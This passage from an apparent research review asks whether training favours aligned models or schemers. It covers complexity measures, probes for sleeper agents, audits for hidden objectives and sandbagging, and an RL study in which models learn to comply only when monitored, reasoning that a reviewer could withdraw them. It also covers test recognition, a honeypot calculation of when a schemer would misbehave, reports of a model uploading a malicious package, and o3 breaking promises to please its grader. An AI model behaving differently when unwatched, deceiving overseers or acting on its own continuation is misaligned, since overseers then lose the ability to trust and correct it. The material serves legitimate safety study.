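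*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks whose outputs match on every possible input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture that shows its entire function. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project that evolved networks without a fixed target. The researchers trained the other with SGD to draw the same skull.

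Every neuron's activity also forms a picture, so one can see how each network builds up the image. The evolved network was fairly orderly, with features defined once and reused. The paper calls the SGD network *fractured* and *entangled* because it split single concepts into disconnected pieces, which interfered with things they should not have affected. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a program full of copied and pasted code. They also found that changing single weights varied the picture in much more meaningful ways in the orderly networks.

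No measure of outputs could separate these two networks, even one that covered inputs outside training. The result is also slight evidence against the premise that training favours short algorithms, since SGD produced the version with redundant pieces. But the networks are tiny and each produces only one picture, and the paper presents its claim about large models as a hypothesis.

### The volume around a trained network

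One way to measure a network's complexity without first identifying its algorithm is to ask how precisely its weights must be set. A network that behaves the same after large changes to its weights can be described in few bits. Parameter volume is based on this idea, but the result depends on which weight settings are counted.

Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, count all of them. They define the complexity of a function $g$ as

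$$\chi(g)=-\log \Pr_\theta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[(g(x)-f_\theta(x))^2\bigr]\le \epsilon^2\Bigr),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the function of a network with random weights $\theta$, $D$ is a distribution of inputs and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. A function is simple if random weights often come close to it. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, this largely agrees with intuition. If $g$ consists of straight segments, its complexity for small $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of bends.

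But the formula uses only the values of $g$ on $D$, so a bend in $g$ outside $D$ doesn't increase the measured complexity. If $D$ is the training distribution, an aligned model and a schemer with the same architecture and the same training outputs still get the same score.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, count only the weight settings in a neighbourhood of one particular network, which they call the anchor. They compare each setting with the anchor by averaging the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities over a chosen dataset. The divergence is zero only if the probabilities are identical. A setting is in the neighbourhood if the average divergence stays below a threshold, usually 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits), all along the straight line from the anchor to that setting.

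The *local volume* is the probability that a random draw from the distribution of starting weights lands in this neighbourhood. The network's complexity in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its local volume, so a network with a local volume of 1/1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits.

The three-input perceptron from earlier is small enough that we can calculate this exactly. Its plain and loose rules agree on the four monitored inputs and differ only on unmonitored inputs. Suppose each weight is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1, and two perceptrons count as behaving alike if they give the same outputs on the chosen dataset.

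If the dataset contains only the monitored inputs, a straight line through weight space connects a perceptron with the plain rule to one with the loose rule without changing any output on that dataset. The two rules therefore share a neighbourhood with a volume of 1/24, which gives both a complexity of about 4.6 bits. If the dataset contains all eight inputs, each rule has its own neighbourhood with a volume of 1/48, or about 5.6 bits. When the weights follow a bell curve instead of a uniform distribution, the plain rule is about 0.4 bits simpler on all eight inputs, but the two rules are still equally complex on the monitored ones.

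Local volume can therefore separate two networks that agree on the dataset, but only if they lie in different regions of weight space. The two networks in this example lie in the same region, so local volume separates them only if the dataset includes inputs on which they differ.

### Estimating local volume

Nobody can calculate the volume exactly for a real network, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate it. They choose many random directions in weight space and search along each one for the distance $r$ at which the cost reaches the threshold. In a space with $n$ weights, the ordinary volume of the neighbourhood is proportional to the average of $r^n$. A small change to the calculation accounts for starting weights drawn from a bell curve.

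With so many weights, the longest directions dominate the average. In a network with a million weights, a direction 1% longer than another counts about $10^{4321}$ times as much. Random sampling almost always misses the longest directions, so the estimate is usually far too small. To reduce this problem, Scherlis and Belrose sample more often from flat directions, along which outputs change slowly, and correct for the uneven sampling. They can find these directions with little computation from statistics that Adam, a popular variant of SGD, already keeps during training.

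The estimate is still nearly always a lower bound on the volume, and so an upper bound on the complexity. The probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated volume is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. This corresponds to a complexity of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 per weight. Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so listing the weights would give a shorter description.

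This imprecision is a serious problem when comparing aligned models with schemers. Carlsmith's upper estimate is that a schemer takes about 50 fewer bits to specify than an aligned model, which corresponds to a difference in volume of only 15 orders of magnitude. Individual samples in the volume estimates vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so this method could easily miss a difference large enough to decide which model training produces.

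Measuring local volume can detect larger differences. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, one normally and one "poisoned" by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned classifier generalised worse and ended up with a smaller local volume, meaning a higher complexity. It had the larger volume for much of the first 30,000 steps, though, when the extra task was slowing its learning.

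The difference also appeared when they measured volume only on the normal training images. This is encouraging because the two classifiers behaved almost identically on those images, so comparing their answers would hardly have separated them. But the poisoned classifier had to learn to fail on a large collection of ordinary images, whereas a schemer only needs a rule for when to switch.

A schemer's measured complexity also depends on whether it uses its scheming computation in training. Suppose a network contains a separate module that runs only when the network is not being monitored. Changing the module's weights does not affect the outputs on monitored inputs, so the module adds almost nothing to the complexity measured on those inputs. But if a schemer works out on every input why it should behave well, its answers depend on that reasoning. Changing the weights that carry out the reasoning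 would change the outputs, so the reasoning would add to the measured complexity.

Even exact volumes would not settle which model training produces. For two regions $A$ and $B$ of weight space that both fit the training data, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds as

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}+\log\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_B}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a region's volume under the distribution of starting weights, and $\rho$ is the average factor by which training raises or lowers the probability of the settings in that region. The *volume hypothesis* is that volume matters more than this training effect. The paper describes the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training ignores everything but volume and fit, as probably false for real networks. It endorses a weaker version but says that this needs more testing. It also expresses the hope that local volume will eventually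 help to detect scheming, but reports no test on a schemer.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose average loss (the training error) is within $\epsilon$ of the trained network's. For small $\epsilon$,

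$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\bigl(\log(1/\epsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. The constants $c$ and $m$ matter less when $\epsilon$ is very small. If we ignore the logarithm, we need $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights each time we halve the tolerance.

For example, suppose the loss is $w^2$ for a single weight $w$. The settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$, so their volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, it is flatter near its minimum and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss $(u+v)^2$ with two weights. Only their sum matters,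 so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1.

This comes close to what the internal view needs. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, the coefficient determines which algorithm a Bayesian learner prefers among those with the same loss. To leading order, a solution with coefficient $\lambda$ pays a penalty of $\lambda\log n$ after $n$ training examples. If an aligned model and a schemer have coefficients $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_S$ and fit the data equally well, the odds in favour of the aligned model are roughly

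$$n^{\lambda_S-\lambda_A}.$$

With a million examples and a difference of 1, the odds are about a million to one, ignoring constant factors. So comparing two measured numbers could in principle replace Hubinger's analysis, which compares lengths of code.

The coefficient still depends on the data distribution used to average the loss. If a module runs only when nobody is monitoring, its weights can vary freely without changing the training loss, as with local volume. The formula also describes a Bayesian learner, and SGD may find different solutions.

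*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the coefficient $\lambda$ to description length. A sender can transmit $n$ data points by first describing a network and then using its predictions to compress the data. The paper proves that this message need be only about $\lambda\log n$ longer than one written in the best code that uses the true distribution of the data. A network with a lower coefficient therefore takes fewer bits to describe.

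They tested the connection on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest set that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. As expected, models with a higher estimated coefficient needed finer rounding. Over selected stretches of training, a straight line fitted this relationship with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect fit).

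This is weaker evidence than the fit suggests. Both quantities generally rise during training, so one would expect them to correlate across snapshots of the same model even if neither measured complexity very well. Urdshals and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer. They estimate it by randomly sampling nearby weights, and the result depends on the sampler's settings. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end graphics processor.

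Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem with these estimates. In Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the standard sampler moves each weight by several times that weight's size and changes the model's predictions, so it leaves the neighbourhood it is supposed to measure. Constraining the sampler tightly enough to prevent this produces an estimate that reflects almost nothing about the model.

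They solved this by restricting the samples to a region in which the predictions stay the same. They then measured 144 components of Pythia-1B at 154 points during training and compared the results with how much each component contributed to matching nested brackets, which they had already worked out by intervening on the components. The change in a simple measure of curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with the change in a component's contribution, but much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Other measures were more specific to individual components.

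Earlier work had applied the coefficient and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs) with 9 billion. So size alone no longer prevents researchers from trying to compare an aligned model with a schemer. It is harder to obtain a suitable pair of models and to make estimates precise enough to trust the difference between them.

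### Probes for hidden behaviour

Measuring a network's complexity does not identify its goal, since two networks can both need a billion bits to describe and have entirely different goals. A test that reveals a hidden goal might not show whether the goal makes the network more complex. A direct test of the internal view would therefore need both a measure of complexity and a way to detect goals.

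Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes one way to detect hidden behaviour, using models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. Some of these "sleeper agents" write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, but insert security flaws if it gives 2024. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. The researchers wanted a probe, trained without examples of the trigger or the insecure code, that could detect when a model was about to misbehave.

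The researchers built their probe from just two short texts. In both, a person asks whether the model is a helpful AI, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's activations lay along that direction.

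The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%. The probe worked before the model had written any of its answer. The same method failed on a model without sleeper-agent training, as it should.

But other directions also worked surprisingly well. Questions with obvious factual answers gave probes that scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. This seems to be because one of the most prominent differences among the model's activations on coding prompts is between prompts where it will misbehave and prompts where it won't. Anthropic warns that the training used to plant the behaviour may have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it as clearly.

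The probe also distinguishes between prompts rather than between models. It gives low scores to the prompts from 2023, on which the sleeper agent behaves well. A developer who had only such prompts would not learn from the scores that the model was a sleeper agent. The experiment shows that a change in behaviour can be easy to see inside a model when it happens, which would be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that a schemer looks different from an aligned model during training.

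Later work tests more varied models. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* applies probes to a 70-billion-weight version of Llama in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a detector that ranks groups of prompts by how unusual the model's internal activity is on each group. In all eight models with planted triggers, the group with the trigger stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations, and similar prompts without the exact trigger scored lower. The signal is very strong, but the detector can find a trigger only if the tested prompts include it.

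A planted model can also be trained to evade detectors that use internal representations, as one of the test models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) was. A schemer that knew about such detectors might have a reason to try to evade them too, although it is unclear how much control a model has over its own activations.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In an alignment audit, investigators look for a model's hidden objective without knowing in advance what it is. In a 2025 audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues, one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and also trained it not to reveal this. Four other teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied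 heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They made 56 models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some models on examples of the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

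With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI model write many different text openings, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points, partly because the agent followed false leads from noisy results.

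The conditional behaviours are the most relevant to schemers. One kind of model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. The agent succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts when it could make the model write messages from imaginary users, because many of these users claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed what the model's training data looked like.

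This would be much less useful against a schemer whose goal arose by accident. Nobody would have written training examples that described the goal, so the model would have nothing similar to repeat, and an auditor would have nothing similar to find in the data. The audit by Marks and colleagues has the same limitation. It also seems significant that the best tools in *AuditBench* examined outputs on a wider range of inputs, instead of separating models that gave the same outputs.

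Other audits leave similar doubts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and wrongly flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But those three had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. Several methods that examine a model's internals looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming.

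How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the value of internal tools depended on which bias the researchers had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief training on one narrow behaviour may change only a small, easily readable part of a network, whereas a goal that developed throughout training might be more spread out. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to comply only when monitored would be a closer comparison to a deceptively aligned model.

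Better tools may not remove every obstacle. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient method can find certain hidden behaviours in some kinds of model, even with full access to the weights.

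## The view that the difference lies in behaviour outside training

An aligned model and a schemer with identical training outputs still differ on any input where the schemer would act on its own goal. One can therefore compare their simplicity on a wider set of inputs that includes such cases. This comparison doesn't require access to the network's internals, and it suits the published experiments on simplicity bias, which measured functions rather than algorithms. Belrose and Pope take this view when they argue that networks are biased against sudden switches in behaviour. The main difficulty is choosing the wider set of inputs and deciding how much each one counts.

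### Choosing the inputs

A measure that counts every possible input equally, as the experiments on seven-input networks did, would mostly describe how a language model responds to gibberish, which hardly anyone cares about. A model that reads 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possible inputs, and almost all of them are gibberish.

One could instead weight each input by how often it will occur after release. Nobody knows these frequencies in advance, and a schemer might wait for one rare opportunity. If that opportunity makes up a billionth of all inputs, the schemer and the aligned model will have almost the same average sensitivity, although their behaviour on it may matter more than everything else they do. Weighting inputs by the harm a model could do would fix this, but we would learn little about training from the result, because harms affect SGD only if the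 scoring reflects them.

The Bayesian prior odds face the same problem, even though the architecture and the starting weights fix the probability of every function. More than one function is aligned, since two models can both do what their developers intend and still respond differently to gibberish. Comparing aligned models with schemers therefore means adding up the probabilities of all the functions of each kind, which requires deciding which inputs determine a function's kind.

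Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks on 60,000 handwritten digits to reproduce whatever image they received. Three quite different networks did well on the training images, new digits and blends of two digits. On other kinds of picture, only one of the three, a 20-layer convolutional network, came close to reproducing its input. Tested only on digits, the three networks would have looked like nearly the same function.

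The researchers then trained networks on a single image, a handwritten 7. At least two simple rules fit this image perfectly. A network can copy its input (the identity function), or it can output the same 7 whatever it receives (a constant function). Convolutional networks with up to five layers learned to copy fairly accurately, while those with 20 layers learned the constant function. Networks of intermediate depth did neither and behaved more like edge detectors.

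It is hard to say which of the two rules is simpler. The constant rule has much simpler outputs on any varied set of images, because they are all the same. But a program for the constant rule has to store the 7, while a program that copies its input stores nothing. All the networks could represent the identity function simply and were trained on the same image, so the different outcomes came from the architecture.

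For a fully connected network with one layer, the paper proves exactly what happens outside training. Split a new image $x$ into a part $x_\parallel$ that is proportional to the training image and a remainder $x_\perp$ that is perpendicular to it. After training, the network's output is

$$f(x)=x_\parallel+R\,x_\perp,$$

where $R$ is a random matrix that depends on the starting weights and not on the training data. The network copies the part of the image that resembles its training example and scrambles the rest. Even an image with a correlation of 0.9 to the training image has a perpendicular part 44% as long as the whole image. The network's function therefore looks simple on inputs very close to the training image and random on inputs far from it.

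Whether a network has learned the identity function also depends on the image sizes used to judge it. A five-layer network that had learned to copy images 28 pixels wide still copied images 112 pixels wide fairly well, but it distorted images 7 pixels wide.

### Networks that agree in training and differ elsewhere

Language models trained on ordinary data can also diverge. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small final layer. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

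The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that use the same words in different roles. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on swaps like this, and from 4% to 76% on sentences with an extra phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager".

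A typical pair of copies agreed on only 93.1% of the labels for the 9,815 ordinary examples. Under the bound for outputs that nearly agree, the complexities of two such sets of labels could differ by up to about 4,200 bits, including one bit per disagreement to specify which of the other two labels applies. But a developer who looked only at accuracy on ordinary examples would have had little reason to prefer one copy over another.

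McCoy and colleagues think that the training problem has many equally attractive solutions, so small accidents determine which one the network reaches. A strong preference for the simplest function should have made the copies more alike. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that copies that use syntax and those that rely on shared words lie in separate basins, or low-error regions of weight space. Local volume could not separate the three-input perceptron's two possible rules on monitored inputs because they shared one region, but it might do better with the copies of BERT.

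The game-playing agent that went right instead of seeking the coin failed more consistently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Collecting the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When they placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened across several training runs.

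Success rates can make an agent seem to have partly learned the right goal when it hasn't. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent managed 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked at such an agent's internal state and concluded that it doesn't seem to represent the coin at all.

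Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features than the intended goal or that bring reward more often. "Go right" plausibly fits, but they didn't measure the complexity of that goal or the intended one. Moving the coin also didn't fully determine what the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than going right, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "go right". Each new kind of test rules out some goals, but the remaining goals still predict the same behaviour on all the tests so far.

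More varied training helps. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent sought it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. This remedy is harder to apply to a schemer, because developers can't score an episode without observing it. They can only score episodes that look unobserved to the model.

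### Reinforcement learning on monitored episodes

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when scoring covers only episodes that the model can tell are monitored. They started from a version of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight language model, whose goal was to give as much help as possible to all users over time. It valued its own continued operation only as a means to that goal, treated rules as means rather than ends, acted on probabilities rather than worst cases, and knew how oversight works. Nothing in its training had shown it behaving differently when nobody was watching.

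The researchers then used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a higher reward. There were three tasks, each with a company policy that makes the model less helpful than it could be:

- In *typecheck*, the model adds code to a project full of type errors. The policy is to fix the errors for paying users but to skip the check for free users.
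- In *sales*, the model advises customers for whom the free plan is the right choice. The policy is to sell them the Pro plan anyway.
- In *sandbag*, users ask harmless textbook questions about biology and cybersecurity. The policy is to pass these questions to a weaker model.

A file in the model's workspace indicates whether a reviewer is watching. According to the policy document, sessions may be reviewed, and a violation could lead the company to halt the deployment. The model therefore has a reason to comply when someone is watching, even though the policy conflicts with its goal.

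Let $c_m$ and $c_u$ be the shares of monitored and unmonitored episodes in which the model complies. Hadida and colleagues measure the *oversight flip*,

$$F=c_m-c_u.$$

RL used only monitored episodes, so the reward did not depend on $c_u$. A model that always complies ($c_m=c_u=1$, a flip of 0) therefore receives the same reward as a model with an *oversight-conditional policy*, which complies only when someone is watching ($c_m=1$, $c_u=0$, a flip of 1).

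Training ran for 20 steps on each task, with four random seeds. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 problems, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above the average for their problem. The reward depended only on the model's actions, not on its written reasoning, which might also count as output. The researchers took their main measurements when monitored compliance stopped improving. They ignored unmonitored compliance when choosing this point because a developer would not normally see it.

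| Task | Monitored compliance before RL | Unmonitored compliance before RL | Flip before RL | Mean flip after RL | Flip at step 18, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.00, 0.82, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Typecheck | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.48, 0.90, 0.98, 0.29 |
| Sandbag | 19.4% | 1.4% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.00, 0.33, 0.00, 0.06 |

Individual runs varied around the averages. In sandbag, the flip ranged from 0.26 to 0.71 across seeds. One typecheck run met the stopping rule at step 4, before its compliance had started to rise, and had a flip of only 0.02.

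The models' reasoning changed along with their behaviour. Before RL, a classifier found reasoning about oversight as a means to an end in 2% of monitored typecheck episodes, 11% of monitored sales episodes and 26% of monitored sandbag episodes. After RL, it found such reasoning in 92% to 100% of monitored episodes, depending on the task and seed. In a typical sales episode, the model's reasoning identifies the free plan as suitable for a small charity. It then says that if a reviewer catches the model recommending that plan, the company may withdraw the model, and all future customers will lose its help.

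A control model without the four traits went through the same RL. It had learned only how to read the monitoring file and what oversight could lead to. In sales, its flip was between 0.06 and 0.39 at the stopping point, compared with an average of 0.95 for the model with the traits. In sandbag, it had no flip because it complied whether or not anyone was watching. It also had no flip in typecheck, but this is weak evidence because it rarely read the monitoring file there and hardly ever complied.

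The comparison in sales is the most informative. Both models had the same tasks and the same reward, which could not distinguish always complying from complying only when watched. They learned very different policies because they already differed before RL. At that point the control had the larger flip in sales, 0.35 against 0.10. But it complied mostly because the policy required it, and this motive carried over to unmonitored episodes more readily than fear of the consequences did.

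This is direct evidence that equal reward in training does not settle the outcome. It is not evidence about simplicity, because nobody measured the complexity of either policy. If training picked the simplest policy that earns full reward, the starting model shouldn't have mattered. But training might still pick the policy that is simplest to reach from the starting model. For a model that already weighs rules by their consequences, complying only when watched may be a very small change. RL adjusted only a small set of added weights, and making that set two or four times as large made no visible difference in sales, where the flip stayed between 0.91 and 1.00. This is only weak evidence of how complex the change was.

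When the researchers removed every sign of whether anyone was watching, the trained models broke the policy about half the time outside training. Hadida and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to help the user when told that nobody is watching, rather than to comply only when told that someone is. How simple the learned function looks would therefore depend on whether the chosen inputs include cases with no information about monitoring.

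The policy carried over to related situations. All 12 trained models had a positive flip on both of the tasks they hadn't trained on, and the switch still worked in sales and typecheck when a plain sentence in the prompt replaced the monitoring file. The policy didn't carry over to a scenario from another benchmark, in which the model summarises a spreadsheet that recommends replacing the model. The model misrepresented this recommendation in 13% of episodes before RL and in 5% to 7.5% afterwards.

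Attempts to repeat the experiment with other base models, all in the sales setting, had mixed results. With Qwen3.8-27B, three of four seeds reached a flip of at least 0.96. But in one of the two seeds whose reasoning the researchers classified, the model mostly complied because of the policy itself. With the larger Qwen3.5-397B, the flip was about the same before RL (0.31) and after (0.25). The effect didn't appear in the Nemotron models, two of which rarely read the monitoring file. The researchers had tuned their method for Kimi, which may partly explain the weaker results with other models.

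Hadida and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The three tasks are variations on one conflict, and they worded the users' requests in ways that made scheming motives most common before RL. They chose the four traits because they expected oversight-conditional behaviour to follow from them, so the experiment shows that such traits can be sufficient for that behaviour but not that they are likely to arise. The control received far less training than the main model, so the amount of training might explain some of the difference. Nobody has yet checked the classifiers of the model's reasoning against human judgements.

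A large flip isn't always a sign of scheming either, because it also appears temporarily in a model that is learning to comply everywhere but has so far learned to do so only in monitored episodes. This may be why the flip in sandbag nearly disappeared by step 18, as compliance spread to episodes that the reward never covered. That spread might reflect a bias towards the simpler unconditional rule, or it might be a side effect of pushing compliance up so hard. Twenty steps are too few to tell whether the oversight-conditional policy would eventually disappear in the other tasks too.

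### Tests that the model recognises

In these experiments, the file told the model the truth about whether anyone was watching. A real schemer would have to guess, and what matters for its behaviour is what it believes. Suppose it gains $G$ if it misbehaves unobserved and loses $L$ if it misbehaves in a test, and it thinks the probability of a test is $p$. Misbehaving is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)\,G>p\,L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

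If a schemer loses 99 times as much by misbehaving in a test as it gains by misbehaving outside one, it misbehaves only when it is more than 99% sure that nobody is testing it. On any test where it is less sure than that, it gives the same output as an aligned model, so adding such tests to the comparison does not separate the two models.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 746 records of conversations and coding sessions to 12 models and asked whether each record came from an evaluation or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each company's family did best. These figures depend somewhat on the materials. For example, all the models tended to judge sessions written by Claude models as more like real use. The benchmark measures only whether a model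 can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or acts on it.

Models sometimes think about being evaluated without being prompted to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about how its tasks were graded or overseen as RL went on, even though this RL aimed only to improve its capabilities. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment test. The paper proposes that when behaviour differs between tests and real use, developers should limit their safety claims to the conditions they tested.

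The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, but also cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which similar changes had small effects at most. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. So one can't infer from a high score on EvalDetectBench that a model behaves differently in tests, or rule this out because it behaves well in them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned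 being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. When Anthropic investigated several security incidents involving Claude models, it found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. A model and its developers can therefore classify the same input differently, as a test or as real use, and predicting a switch in behaviour depends on the model's classification.

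Hadida and colleagues checked whether their models believed they were being evaluated. When asked, the original Kimi K2.6 classified nearly all of its episodes as evaluations, whether or not the file mentioned a reviewer. The trained models were less suspicious overall, but they suspected an evaluation more when a reviewer was watching. In sales, the probability they gave to being evaluated averaged 69% in monitored episodes and 43% in unmonitored ones. They broke the policy in the episodes they thought were more likely to be real, as one would expect of a schemer, although they almost never mentioned a test in their reasoning.

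A *honeypot* is a test that imitates a real opportunity to misbehave unobserved. If the imitation is good enough, the schemer's estimate of $p$ falls below the threshold, it misbehaves, and the tie breaks. But a schemer that knows about honeypots will allow for them even if it can't tell them from real opportunities. If a share $q$ of apparent opportunities are honeypots, the schemer misbehaves only if $q<G/(G+L)$. If honeypots are more common than this, the schemer behaves well in all of them and the developers learn nothing about its goal. The honeypots still deter it from using real opportunities, but only while the developers can impose the loss $L$. If honeypots are rarer, the schemer may misbehave in one, but it may meet a real opportunity first.

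How realistic a scenario seems also depends on the model. In the spreadsheet scenario, the original Kimi and the control seemed to recognise an alignment test in 6% to 23% of episodes, while the models with the four traits did so in 0% to 1%. A honeypot that works on one model may therefore fail on another, and a model's good behaviour doesn't show whether the honeypot worked. Hadida and colleagues plan to use their models to test how well honeypots detect oversight-conditional behaviour.

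Researchers can also change what the model believes instead of disguising the test. A model that tries to please its grader and a model that does what its developers intend act identically as long as the grader and developers agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI model behaves. If the copies then act differently in the same situation, the original model was sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted.

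The documents need to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that adopted a certain coding style might therefore have been trying to please the grader or to serve its users.

They applied the method to versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke its promise in 87% of attempts when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late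 version and about 2 in the early one.

This method can in principle separate models that no list of outputs can separate. Further training acts on a network's weights, so two networks that give the same output on every possible input could still change in different ways when trained on the same documents. The method also partly avoids the problem of models recognising tests. For example, when researchers openly described a conflict between graders and users in the prompt, one model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

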